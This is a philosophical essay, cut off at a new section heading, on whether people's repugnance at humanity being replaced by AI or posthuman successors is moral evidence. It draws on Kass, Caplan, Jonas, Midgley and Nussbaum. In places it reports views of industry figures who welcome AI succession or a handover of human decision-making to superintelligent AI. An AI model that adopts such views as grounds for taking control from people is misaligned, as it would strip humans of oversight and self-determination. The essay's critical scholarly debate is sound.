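# Repugnance at the Replacement of Humanity as Moral Evidence

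## Human replacement, and what it means for a feeling to be evidence

Succession, or replacement, happens when humanity ends and other beings take its place. The successors might be artificial intelligences or posthumans, who are human descendants so changed by technology that they are no longer *Homo sapiens*. Successionism is the view that this replacement would be good, or at least acceptable, if the successors were worthy. Many people recoil from the view before they have thought of an argument against it.

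Philosophers disagree about how much weight such repugnance deserves as evidence. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in a debate about human cloning that repugnance can express wisdom, while others think it is a bias that a careful person should set aside. Repugnance at the replacement of humanity is also hard to test, because humanity has never been replaced and nobody can check the feeling against the outcome.

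### Extinction with and without successors

The most useful vocabulary comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of human extinction and is a fierce critic of successionism. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) uses "terminal extinction" for the case in which *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns, and "final extinction" for the case in which it also leaves no successors. Succession is therefore terminal extinction without final extinction. In one of Torres's examples, genetic engineers produce a posthuman species over a generation or two, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* then die out. In another, computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines while the human population dwindles to nothing. Torres adds "normative extinction" for the case in which the successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

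Usage varies, even within Torres's own work. In *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a Daily Nous discussion of a survey, Torres includes the absence of successors in "terminal extinction", so the term there means what the earlier article calls "final extinction".

The word "humanity" is just as ambiguous. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that a machine that met this condition could kill every living person without causing "human extinction". Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen even though one wants to save the species and the other is working to replace it. The feeling is ambiguous in the same way, since someone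 who shudders at the words "human extinction" may be picturing an empty planet, and many successionists would shudder at that too. The reaction bears on succession only if the person still has it when told that flourishing successors would take our place.

Torres also separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Almost everyone objects to a process that involves mass killing. What Torres calls equivalence views object only to the process, so if everyone freely decided to have no children, and no one suffered, nothing bad would have happened. Further-loss views also object to what is lost afterward, such as the future lives that never begin or the art and knowledge that nobody is left to care for. Horror at replacement could therefore be horror at eight billion deaths, in which case it would be good evidence about killing but almost no evidence about a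 slow and voluntary replacement.

### Who welcomes succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is the best-known defender of human replacement. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable because no government or consensus controls the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Inevitability does not make succession good, and Sutton allowed that some versions would be bad. He welcomes it for a separate reason, which is that he sees designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and thinks people should be proud of giving rise to them. He also said that he wanted change to be voluntary and not imposed. AI Frontiers'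 *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay hostile to successionism, quotes him as saying that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction "would be OK".

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events about the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to take over. Sigal Samuel attended one in New York in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it, and asked whether the flame should pass to a better carrier. The views of Larry Page, Google's co-founder, are known through other people's accounts. He reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for resisting the idea that digital minds should take over. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential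 Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) attributes to him the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, citing Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* for the wording.

Estimates of how many people in the industry agree are guesswork. AI Frontiers reports estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they think AIs will be morally better than people, and about one in twenty because they think AIs will be fitter to survive.

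By late 2026 the argument had become public. Musk had long voiced the fear that humanity was only a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a biological bootloader. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes him as still concerned about AI safety.

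The word "successionism" has become contentious. Journalists mostly apply it to people who would let newly built AIs displace us. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that this usage hides a larger group, who reject that plan but want transformed humans, such as people with uploaded minds, to replace the biological species. Both outcomes are succession in the broad sense, but people may well feel differently about them.

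### Handover is a different proposal

Much of the quarrel of November and December 2026 concerned a "handover", in which humans survive but AI directs the future. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) distinguishes support for a handover from welcoming human extinction, and finds support for a handover far more common in San Francisco. Her main example is the essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people could satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity.

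In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that people should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken publicly against ceding human agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Williams (2026) was not persuaded by the denial, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the denial matched Amodei's earlier statements, but thought that nobody had a workable alternative to handover except not building superintelligence.

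Teslo's complaints about handover concern democracy, consent and whether people would still be useful to one another, and they would apply even if every human lived to a great age. A person can hate handover for those reasons without having any view about extinction, so its unpopularity is poor evidence of how people feel about succession. Torres, however, thinks handover and succession are hard to separate in practice, because posthumans who ran the world would have little reason to keep a useless older species around. That is a prediction about where coexistence would lead, and someone who doubts it can accept one proposal and reject the other.

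### Why an intuition counts for anything

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from an argument. The standard example is that torturing a child for fun is wrong. Many philosophers give such judgements some initial weight. Michael Huemer defends the general principle that if something seems true to a person, that person has some justification for believing it until they have grounds to doubt it. People treat sight and memory this way, and it is hard to see how they could do otherwise, since any check on a memory relies on other memories.

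Moral arguments also need starting premises. The case for replacement usually starts from the premise that wellbeing matters equally whoever has it, and people who accept this do so largely because it seems right. A critic who appeals to a contrary intuition is relying on the same kind of support. AI Frontiers does this with the "utility monster", an imaginary being that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that a theory aimed at the greatest total wellbeing would give it everything and leave humans nothing. Most people find this conclusion appalling, and critics take that as a reason to doubt the theory. A committed utilitarian can answer that the theory is better supported than the reaction, but can't easily claim that intuitions never count, because the utilitarian premise also rests largely on intuition.

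An intuition can also count as evidence without an explanation. Fanciullo observes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that many people think extinction would be very bad but disagree about why.

Repugnance is different from intuition. It is a strong, immediate aversion that a person experiences as a sign that something is wrong, whether or not they believe that it is. A medical student can feel sick at a first dissection and still judge it proper. Someone who recoils from replacement and also judges it wrong has both the repugnance and the intuition, and it is fair to ask whether the judgement has any support apart from the feeling.

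### How much evidence

People tend to run together three questions about this reaction: how common it is, what causes it, and whether it indicates that replacement would be wrong. Samuel writes in Vox that the average person would probably find the worthy-successor view repugnant, which is a claim about how common the reaction is that polls can test. Sutton told Patel that people may regard AIs as offspring and be proud, or decide that AIs are "not us" and be horrified, and that this felt to him like a choice. His remark suggests that the horror may depend on whom a person counts as kin, which experiments could investigate. But a universal reaction can still be misleading, and a humble cause doesn't make a reaction unreliable, so polls and experiments wouldn't by themselves settle whether the reaction is evidence that replacement would be wrong.

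Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the question about wrongness turns on. In its odds form, the odds that replacement is wrong after one learns of the reaction equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the reaction is if replacement is wrong than if it is permissible:

P(wrong | reaction) / P(permissible | reaction) = P(wrong) / P(permissible) × P(reaction | wrong) / P(reaction | permissible)

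The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that, among acts of some relevant kind, people recoil from 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the permissible ones. The ratio is then 3. Someone who began at even odds that replacement is wrong should move to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Someone who began at 1 to 9 should move to 1 to 3, or 25%, and so can accept the reaction as evidence while still thinking replacement is probably permissible. If people recoil from 90% of wrong and permissible acts alike, the ratio is 1 and the reaction is not evidence, however strong it feels.

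These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. It is also odd to ask how likely the reaction would be if replacement were permissible, because most philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. The practical way around this is to check the reaction's track record, by asking how often people have recoiled from wrong acts that resemble replacement, and how often from harmless ones. But it is hard to decide which acts resemble it. Mass death and new medical technology are both candidates, and I expect the ratio of the two rates would be different for each.

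A widespread reaction is weaker evidence when people's reactions share a cause. Ten independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of about 58. But if all ten recoil because of a shared instinct or a film they have all seen, the other nine add little to the first.

### Evidence against a belief and evidence against its source

Suppose you believe a wall is red because it looks red. If a friend who painted it tells you it is white, that is evidence that your belief is false. If you instead notice a red lamp shining on the wall, the wall's appearance becomes weak evidence of its colour, but the lamp gives you no reason to think the wall is some other colour. Philosophers, following John Pollock, call the friend's testimony a rebutting defeater and the lamp an undercutting one.

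Arguments about replacement come in both kinds. The philosopher Derek Shiller's argument that artificial creatures could have better lives than ours opposes the belief that replacement is wrong. A finding that people recoil only because the idea is unfamiliar would instead undercut the recoil as evidence. In the formula, undercutting evidence moves the likelihood ratio back towards 1, so the person who had moved from even odds to 75% returns to even odds and goes no lower. Discrediting the feeling therefore doesn't show that replacement is fine, which would take a separate argument in its favour.

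The test applies to agreeable feelings too. Faggella's audience applauded, and Sutton recommends pride. If an account of where horror comes from can weaken it as evidence, an account of where awe at cosmic progress comes from can weaken that awe as evidence too.

### What "repugnance" may cover

Disgust, in the narrow sense, is revulsion tied to contamination, and its primary objects are things like bodily waste and spoiled food. Some people may feel it at the thought of brains merged with machines, but it is less obvious that anyone feels it about a world that has well-run computers and no children.

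Horror is closer to what Sutton described, and it is often a response to killing or helplessness. Grief is a response to loss. The narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* lists what will vanish with humanity, including poetry, music and laughter, and the philosopher Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Others express loyalty. Teslo writes of parents who look at their children and want a world in which those children have a future. Samuel writes that "we're valuable to us", since value is always value to someone.

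A criticism that succeeds against one of these feelings may not apply to the others. Evidence that disgust misfires at harmless things that remind people of contamination would not count against grief, which responds to loss. Page's reported charge of speciesism applies to loyalty, because it treats preference for one's own species as a prejudice like preference for one's own race. It does not apply to someone who would mourn the end of any civilisation, human or not.

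## Kass's argument that repugnance can express wisdom

In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a lamb they had cloned from a cell of an adult ewe. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning research and gave a national bioethics commission ninety days to report. Leon Kass, who had trained as a physician and biochemist and had opposed human cloning in print since 1967, testified to the commission in March and published his essay in *The New Republic* in June. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an expanded version for a law review, Kass (1998) complained that the commission had condemned cloning only because it was not yet safe, so the commissioners would have no agreed reason to object if the technique improved. He thought ordinary people already had a better reason, though many couldn't say what it was.

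### The argument, step by step

Kass begins with the words people used to describe human cloning, such as "grotesque" and "revolting". He says they recoiled from the idea of a woman giving birth to a genetic copy of her own father, or of parents conceiving a child as an exact replacement for one who had died. He then concedes that "Revulsion is not an argument", and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though "not always for the better". His next claim made the essay famous: in "crucial cases", repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words.

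His examples are father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, the mutilation of a corpse, the eating of human flesh, rape and murder. He asks whether anyone can give an argument "fully adequate" to the horror of these acts, and whether a person who fails to give one should therefore distrust the horror. "Not at all", he answers. He is more suspicious of people who explain the wrong of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding. That is a fair point, since a father and adult daughter who could not conceive would still horrify nearly everyone. (Psychologists later gave the name "moral dumbfounding" to the inability to defend such a verdict.)

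Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Acts such as consensual father-daughter incest and cannibalism are gravely wrong.
2. Nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of these acts.
3. The lack of such an argument does not make the horror suspect.
4. So repugnance is sometimes a sound response to a wrong that reason cannot fully explain.
5. Repugnance at human cloning is a response of this kind. It responds to a violation of things people rightly hold dear, and not to strangeness or novelty.
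6. So repugnance at human cloning is good evidence that human cloning is wrong.

A critic can accept everything down to step 4 and still reject the conclusion. Step 4 is only the claim that some repugnance is wise, which is compatible with most repugnance being foolish. Premise 2 is also less impressive than it looks. It's not hard to explain what is wrong with murder, and if such explanations are not "fully adequate", neither are the arguments for almost any moral belief, including the beliefs of people who want to allow cloning.

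The argument depends on premise 5, which Kass mostly asserts. He says that people "intuit and feel, immediately and without argument" that cloning is a violation. But someone who recoils because cloning is strange may also feel that they are perceiving something wrong, and they can't tell from the feeling alone what caused it.

### A reason to look harder, or a ground for a ban

Kass's essay supports both a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, repugnance is a reason to examine a practice more closely, because if nearly everyone recoils from it, something may be wrong that the usual analysis has missed. On the strong reading, repugnance can justify a ban without further argument. Kass writes that repugnance "need not stand naked before the bar of reason" and then offers reasons, which fits the weak reading. The strong reading is supported by his claims that "generalized horror and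 revulsion are prima facie evidence of foulness and violation", meaning evidence that stands until someone rebuts it, and that the burden of argument falls "entirely" on those who would dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

A burden of argument is not quite a ban, because the other side might meet it, but Kass makes it very hard to meet. Even if a defender of cloning answered every objection he spells out, Kass could still reply that the heart has reasons that reason "cannot entirely know". In practice, his position comes close to the strong reading.

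The weak reading needs much less evidence than the strong one. If looking closer takes little effort, a likelihood ratio only a little above 1 is enough to justify it, just as a smoke alarm that usually goes off because of toast is still a reason to check the kitchen. The strong reading needs a ratio large enough to outweigh the case for the practice. The essay does not show that repugnance is that reliable.

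Kass later softened the passage. He wrote "In crucial cases" in both the magazine and law review versions of *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. But in *The Ethics of Cloning*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Kass (2001) reprinted a newer essay with the phrase "In some crucial cases". The original could mean that repugnance is wise whenever the matter is grave enough, while the revision allows that repugnance may be foolish on some grave matters. In the 2001 passage, he also dropped the answer "Not at all", added "I suggest" before the claim about cloning, and omitted the sentence about who bears the burden of argument. These changes favour the weak reading, although he made them while urging Congress to outlaw human cloning.

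### What the feeling adds to the ordinary arguments

Most of Kass's essay consists of ordinary arguments, though critics sometimes write as if he offered only repugnance. He numbered four of these arguments for the House. He argued that cloning would be an unethical experiment on the child, since Wilmut's team had transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb. It would threaten the child's identity, because the clone would be a later-born twin of its own parent and people would always compare the two. It would turn procreation into manufacture, in which the maker stands above the thing made. And it would be a kind of despotism, because parents who had chosen a child's whole genotype would have expectations for the child rather than the hopes other parents have.

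Anyone can weigh these objections without feeling repugnance, but the feeling may help people find them in the first place. Kass complains that bioethicists discuss reproductive technology as a neutral technique, a matter of individual rights, or a way to improve children, and that all three approaches miss what it means to have a child. Repugnance might well draw attention to something they had left out, but this contribution supports only the weak reading.

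The feeling is further evidence only if it responds to something beyond the four objections. If people recoil because cloning would confuse kinship, then counting both the confusion and the recoil against cloning counts the same thing twice. If cloning became safe and cloned children grew up loved, with nobody comparing them to anyone, people who still recoiled might be sensing a wrong that no one has yet named, or they might be reacting to something with no moral importance, and they couldn't tell which from the strength of the feeling.

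### Telling wise repugnance from foolish

Kass admits that some past repugnances were mistaken, so he needs a way to identify the wise ones. He has to solve this selection problem without first deciding whether the act is wrong, because otherwise the repugnance adds nothing to the moral verdict.

Kass limits his claim to "crucial" cases, but that does not settle when repugnance is wise. If crucial cases are those that concern grave matters such as sex, birth and kinship, they include the old horror at interracial marriage, which was a disgrace. If they are instead the cases in which repugnance is sound, the claim is true by definition and does not help anyone who is unsure about cloning.

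Kass also stresses how widely people share the reaction to cloning, among believers and atheists, scientists and the general public. Such wide agreement rules out some private quirks but not a prejudice shared by a whole society, and several repugnances that people have since abandoned were prejudices of that kind. Kass also can't rely on what the repugnance feels like. A reader's comment on Econlib, an economics website, quotes a passage from his book *The Hungry Soul* about licking an ice cream cone, a "catlike activity" that he says still offends people who know better than to eat in public. He presumably would not call this a crucial case, so he needs something other than the sense of offence to distinguish it from the cases that are.

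The remaining option is to trust only the repugnances that people can at least partly explain. This is sensible, but it gives up the strong reading, because the explanations then determine which repugnances to trust.

Asking Kass to prove that repugnance is reliable would be unfair, since nobody can prove that eyesight is reliable either. But people know that sight is unreliable in conditions such as fog or coloured light, and they can recognise those conditions without already knowing what the object looks like. A solution to the selection problem would be a similar list of conditions in which repugnance is unreliable.

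### Caplan's four tests

The economist Bryan Caplan offered such a list in a 2009 post on Econlib. He shares much of Kass's starting point. He is an ethical intuitionist, who holds that people can know some moral truths directly, and he thinks moral theory should begin from simple concrete cases. But he rejects Kass's argument. He considers an intuition to be what a person judges on calm reflection, and he thinks Kass is trying to work his readers up. Caplan says he feels faint at the sight of a syringe but gets his injections anyway.

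Caplan calls repugnance "habitually unreliable" and lists things that have repelled people without being wrong, among them vaccination, dissection, caesarean sections, religious toleration and interracial marriage. The list cannot establish how often repugnance is mistaken, because he picked harmless things that repel people to suit his argument. Kass is just as selective in naming wrongs that repel people. Neither list counts wrong acts that repel almost nobody, such as tax fraud.

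Caplan's tests are more useful than the list. He would discount repugnance when the thing is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the insides of the body, when other people encourage the reaction, and when people easily get used to the thing. His example of the last is *in vitro* fertilisation, which sounds unpleasant when described but which people accept once they meet the happy parents. He thinks human cloning meets all four conditions.

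A person can check most of these conditions without settling the moral question, as the selection problem requires. But the conditions are rough. Parents and teachers also encourage repugnance at cruelty, and nobody should discount it for that reason. People can also get used to terrible things. Kass quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, "man gets used to everything-the beast!" Caplan answers that people adapt much faster to some things than to others, often because they learn that the thing is less bad than they had imagined. That is plausible for *in vitro* fertilisation. But in general, a person needs some independent view of whether a practice is wrong to tell whether habit has corrected a feeling or dulled it.

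One of Caplan's readers, an identical twin, objected that cloning is already familiar, since twins are clones and nobody recoils from them. Kass had already answered this comparison, arguing that natural twins are the same age and arise by chance, while a clone would be a deliberate copy of an older person. Even so, the example shows that genetic sameness is not what repels people about cloning.

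### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

Kass names the philosopher Hans Jonas as one of the "wise and courageous voices" that opposed cloning in an earlier generation. The best-known idea in Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, is the "heuristics of fear". Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *The Heuristics of Fear* that, for Jonas, a "revulsion of feeling which acts ahead of knowledge" can show people what they value, because they recognise what they don't want much sooner than what they do. Jonas concluded that moral philosophy should consult fears before wishes. He called this fear an extremely useful "first word" in the search for the good, but not the last. Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that Jonas bases the duty itself on his theory of being and responsibility, not on fear.

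Jonas holds something like the weak reading, and his fear is also less spontaneous than Kass's repugnance. In the lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) conceded that ordinary fear works for dangers close enough to hit us but fails for distant ones. By 1979 his solution was that people have a duty to seek out fear of distant dangers "by an effort of reason and imagination". Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, interprets this as a demand for deliberate acts of imagination, through which people might revise their feelings about future generations.

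This makes Jonas a better guide to the far future than Kass, but it makes the feeling weaker evidence. A person who sets out to become afraid will probably succeed whether or not the danger is real, so we can learn little from the fact that they are afraid. The fear is valuable for what the person notices while imagining the outcome, which others can examine.

Jonas also comes closer to discussing succession than Kass does. His 1972 lecture proposes an imperative to protect "the permanence of genuine human life". He argues that earlier ethics took the presence of human beings for granted, and that technology has made preserving it an obligation. He thinks the obligation would hold even if unhappiness were always to outweigh happiness, so a promise of happier successors would not by itself release anyone from it. The successors' own contentment would not do so either, since we might have made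 their wishes ourselves. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a book review in the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas considered descendants who did not mind having lost their human dignity and replied that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation".

Jonas's reason for the obligation, however, may not protect humans in particular. He says humanity must continue because it is "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", and in the later book he ties the possibility of responsibility to the existence of human beings. A successionist can ask why responsibility requires humans. If artificial minds could also bear it, they would preserve the foothold, and Jonas would need a further reason to insist on humans. If they could not, his argument counts strongly against replacing humans with them, regardless of what anyone feels.

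### Midgley on the "yuk factor"

The British philosopher Mary Midgley gave the most moderate defence of repugnance in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000). She argued that repugnance sometimes has its roots in legitimate objections, which can in time be "spelled out, weighed, and either endorsed or dismissed", and that people should not dismiss it at the outset as "mere feeling". The philosophers Rebecca Roache and Steve Clarke have also recommended reflecting on repugnance before obeying or ignoring it.

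Midgley avoids the problem of choosing which feelings of repugnance to trust by judging them by the reasons behind them. She expects the objection to be stated openly and accepts that it may then fail. Kass, by contrast, thinks repugnance can express wisdom that reason may never be able to articulate.

In *Are chimeras ‘natural’?*, Gonzalez-Arnal argues that one such objection fails. Chimeras, in this debate, are organisms that combine material from different species. On Gonzalez-Arnal's account, Midgley links the "yuk" feeling about them to their being unnatural, but current evolutionary biology gives no reason to call them unnatural. Gonzalez-Arnal concludes that the feeling should not count in a moral evaluation of the technology. Midgley could answer that her method worked as intended, since someone spelled out the objection and found that it failed. But "unnatural" may also have been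 a clumsy word for some other worry, to which the biology would not be relevant.

### From cloning to succession

Kass himself connected cloning to the future of the species. In the 2001 essay, he treats cloning as the gateway to redesigning human beings and writes that "No friend of humanity cheers for a post-human future". The line is memorable but contains no argument, since successionists would say they are friends of what matters in humanity.

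Similar appeals have now been made about AI. A guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026 describes the elimination of humankind as something most people would consider "appalling", and utilitarian impartiality as "chillingly impersonal and inhuman" to many. It is an advocacy piece that asks the US government to keep utilitarian views from guiding AI development, and it cites no survey of what most people think. Like Kass's essay, it bases a political demand on widespread repugnance, supported by a partial explanation. Its explanation is Eigenism, the theory that a person should care about another's wellbeing in proportion to how closely the two are connected.

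Eigenism adds little evidence beyond the repugnance itself, because AI Frontiers recommends it largely for agreeing with common intuitions. It might not even rule out succession. On this theory, someone with close ties to an uploaded daughter and none to most living people could care more about the posthuman future than about the human one. The commentary's appeal to democracy is stronger, because a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's future against the public's wishes, even if the public's repugnance were no evidence of right and wrong.

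Some of Kass's objections to cloning apply to AI successors better than others. He does not object to replacement as such. He writes that parents who have a child open themselves to their "replacement" and accept the limits of their control. Richard Sutton talks about AIs as offspring in a similar way. Kass would answer that children are begotten and machines are made, so his objection about manufacture applies fully to AI successors, and does so long before humanity dies out. His objection about despotism reverses, because the danger in cloning is the maker's power over the child, while an AI able to replace humanity would have power over its makers.

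A larger difference is that cloning adds a person to a human world that otherwise goes on, while succession removes everyone. Kass also had to explain how cloning could wrong a child who would not otherwise exist, but no such argument is needed to explain why a violent succession would wrong people. Evidence from repugnance would therefore matter most for a voluntary succession, which is the kind least like Kass's worst examples, rape and murder.

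Succession is also permanent. A country could reverse a mistaken decision to allow or ban cloning, but after a mistaken succession there would be no humans left to change their minds. Jonas gave bad forecasts priority over good ones when the stakes were this high, and many people who feel no repugnance would agree with him. But this argument rests on irreversibility and uncertainty. Because false reassurance would be worse than a false alarm, people should hesitate on less evidence, but this doesn't make repugnance any more accurate.

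The biggest weakness in the analogy between succession and acts such as incest and murder is that nobody has experienced succession. Families and courts have dealt with the consequences of incest and murder for thousands of years, so people's horror has had ample time to adjust to what these acts do. Cloning was somewhere in between in 1997, since twins and children conceived *in vitro* offered partial comparisons. A defender of the reaction can say that people do know parts of succession, such as the death of a family line or the loss of a language, and that their horror extends what they learned from those losses. This is possible, but the defender would still have to show that these parts are what make succession wrong, and that they would be present in a gradual and willing replacement.

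Caplan's tests count less against repugnance at succession than against repugnance at cloning. Succession is extremely unfamiliar. The test about bodies applies at most to mergers of brains and machines. Campaigners encourage the horror, as AI Frontiers does, though some people in the AI industry encourage the opposite feeling. The test of whether people would get used to succession is hard to apply. A generation living beside posthumans might lose its repugnance towards them, which would be some evidence about coexistence. It would be weaker evidence about the disappearance of the last humans, because no humans would be left to get used to that.

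## Nussbaum's case against disgust, and the replies

Caplan would discount repugnance that arises under certain conditions. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects more generally to disgust, one of the emotions that repugnance may contain. Her book *Hiding from Humanity* is about the use of disgust and shame in law. In its second chapter, *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, Nussbaum (2004) argues that the thoughts that make up disgust are mostly irrational, and that no society should ban a harmless act because people find it disgusting.

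### Judging an emotion by its thoughts

Nussbaum does not object to emotions as such. She holds that an emotion contains thoughts about what matters to a person, and that people can assess those thoughts as they would any other beliefs. An angry person thinks that someone has wrongfully caused harm. The anger is mistaken if no harm occurred, if someone else caused it, or if what was harmed matters less than the person supposes. The Roman philosopher Seneca, for example, criticised himself for getting angry when a host gave him a lowly seat at dinner.

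Whether an emotion is reasonable usually depends on the case. Anger, for example, is neither reasonable nor unreasonable in general. But Nussbaum thinks a few types of emotion deserve suspicion in every instance, because of their content and how people come to feel them. She suggests jealousy may be one, and her main example is disgust. Her argument therefore depends on a psychological claim about the content of disgust.

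### Rozin's account of disgust

She takes that claim largely from the psychologist Paul Rozin. He defines disgust as revulsion at the prospect of taking an offensive object into the body, especially by mouth. The object is a contaminant, meaning that it would spoil good food by touching it. People think of sand and marigolds as unsuitable to eat, but not disgusting. In *Body, Psyche, and Culture* (1997), Haidt, Rozin and colleagues found seven kinds of things that provoke disgust in an American sample: food, animals, body products, sexual deviance, breaches of the body's outer envelope, poor hygiene and contact with death.

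Rozin's experiments, as Nussbaum describes them, distinguish disgust from distaste and from a sense of danger. He had people sniff two vials with the same smell of decay, and told them that one held cheese and the other faeces. People who thought they were smelling cheese usually liked it, and those who thought it was faeces were repelled, so the reaction depended on what they believed the object was. As for danger, people will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is removed, but they refuse a sterilised cockroach. Many won't even swallow one sealed in an indigestible capsule.

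Rozin explains such refusals with two "laws of sympathetic magic". Under the law of contagion, people act as if things that have touched continue to affect each other. After a dead cockroach has fallen into a glass of juice, people avoid that type of juice. Under the law of similarity, people treat things that look alike as if they were alike. They reject chocolate fudge shaped like dog faeces and soup from a sterile bedpan.

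These results bear on the likelihood ratio. Disgust separates cockroaches from bread fairly well, and cockroaches are more likely to make people ill. But people still refuse a cockroach they know is sterile, so their disgust gives almost no information about which cockroaches are dangerous. Judging whether a peaceful replacement would be wrong likewise requires telling some replacements from others, and a feeling that stays the same whatever one learns about the case can't help much with that.

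Nussbaum then asks why people find these particular things disgusting. Nearly all of them are animals or animal products. Tears, which people think of as uniquely human, are the one bodily secretion that does not disgust them. Rozin and others conclude that disgust helps people maintain a boundary between themselves and animals. Nussbaum amends this, because nobody is disgusted by an animal's strength or speed. She argues that disgust is a rejection of the vulnerability to decay that people share with other animals. On her account, disgust is irrational because it relies on mostly magical ideas of contamination and because it expresses a wish to be "nonanimal and immortal", which no human being is.

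The experiments support the first charge much better than the second. They show people thinking about contamination, but not that someone who refuses a cockroach is thinking, even unconsciously, about their own death. A crude defence against infection would explain much of this behaviour. Nussbaum accepts that disgust may have evolved as such a defence, but replies that this leaves plenty of room for teaching. Children show no full-blown disgust until about the age of four, and they learn it from their parents. She also appeals to the psychoanalytic writers Sigmund Freud and Ernest Becker, whose interpretations are at least as hard to test as her own.

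### Projection onto groups of people

Faeces and corpses disgust people nearly everywhere, but societies differ a good deal in what else they teach people to find disgusting. Nussbaum's most serious charge is that societies extend disgust to people. In what she calls projective disgust, a dominant group imagines that another group is slimy, smelly or rotten, and uses that group as a buffer between itself and its own animality.

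Nussbaum's examples differ in how the projection starts. Antisemitic propagandists depicted Jews as soft, oozing parasites in the clean body of the German nation, although nothing about Jewish bodies prompted the idea. They wanted a group to despise, so they taught people to find Jews disgusting. Misogynistic disgust starts more from the body, since women give birth and menstruate. Men in almost every society have treated women as polluting. Writing about the United States in 2004, Nussbaum thought that male disgust at gay men came from men's anxiety about being penetrated, and she noted that women seldom shared this disgust.

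Caplan's list of mistaken repugnances showed that people are sometimes wrong, but not why. If Nussbaum is right, disgust errs in a predictable direction, against people whom a dominant group already wants to keep at a distance. Wide agreement within that group is then weak evidence that the disgust is justified, since all its members benefit from the feeling.

### Indignation and reasons that others can share

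Nussbaum contrasts disgust with indignation, which is anger at a wrong. Indignation rests on a claim that somebody has done harm, which other people can check. In *Discussing Disgust*, Sanchez's interview with her for *Reason* magazine, Nussbaum says that if someone had murdered her child, she could give you her reasons for anger, and if you accepted them you would come to share her outrage. Disgust offers no comparable reasons. To persuade someone who likes bats that bats are disgusting, Nussbaum writes, you could only describe the wet mouth and the rodent-like body and hope the description reminded them of something they already found disgusting.

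She finds the same difference in a political campaign. Supporters of Colorado's Amendment 2, which barred local laws against discrimination over sexual orientation, circulated pamphlets claiming that gay men ate faeces and drank blood. In court, the amendment's defenders talked instead about "special rights" and dangers to society, and their opponents brought up the pamphlets. Nussbaum takes the defenders' reluctance as a sign that they knew disgust was not a reason they could offer to everyone.

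Nussbaum argues that indignation is relevant to law because it involves the claim that someone has wrongfully done serious harm, and the law should act on that claim if it survives scrutiny. Indignation can still be badly mistaken. Courts once treated a husband's anger at his wife's infidelity as an excuse for killing, for example. Disgust involves the claim that something pollutes us. If a neighbour has poisoned the water supply, this is a claim about harm and disgust adds nothing to it. If two men are having sex in their own bedroom, it's hard to say what the pollution consists of.

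The contrast is stronger as an argument about law than as an argument about evidence. Citizens owe one another reasons for the laws they impose, so a feeling nobody can explain is a bad basis for a ban even if it is accurate. But it might be accurate, just as a cook can be right that the fish is off without being able to say how she knows. Whether disgust is evidence of wrongness depends on how often it is right, even if people can't give reasons for it that others could share.

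### Devlin's bus passenger and Kass's six examples

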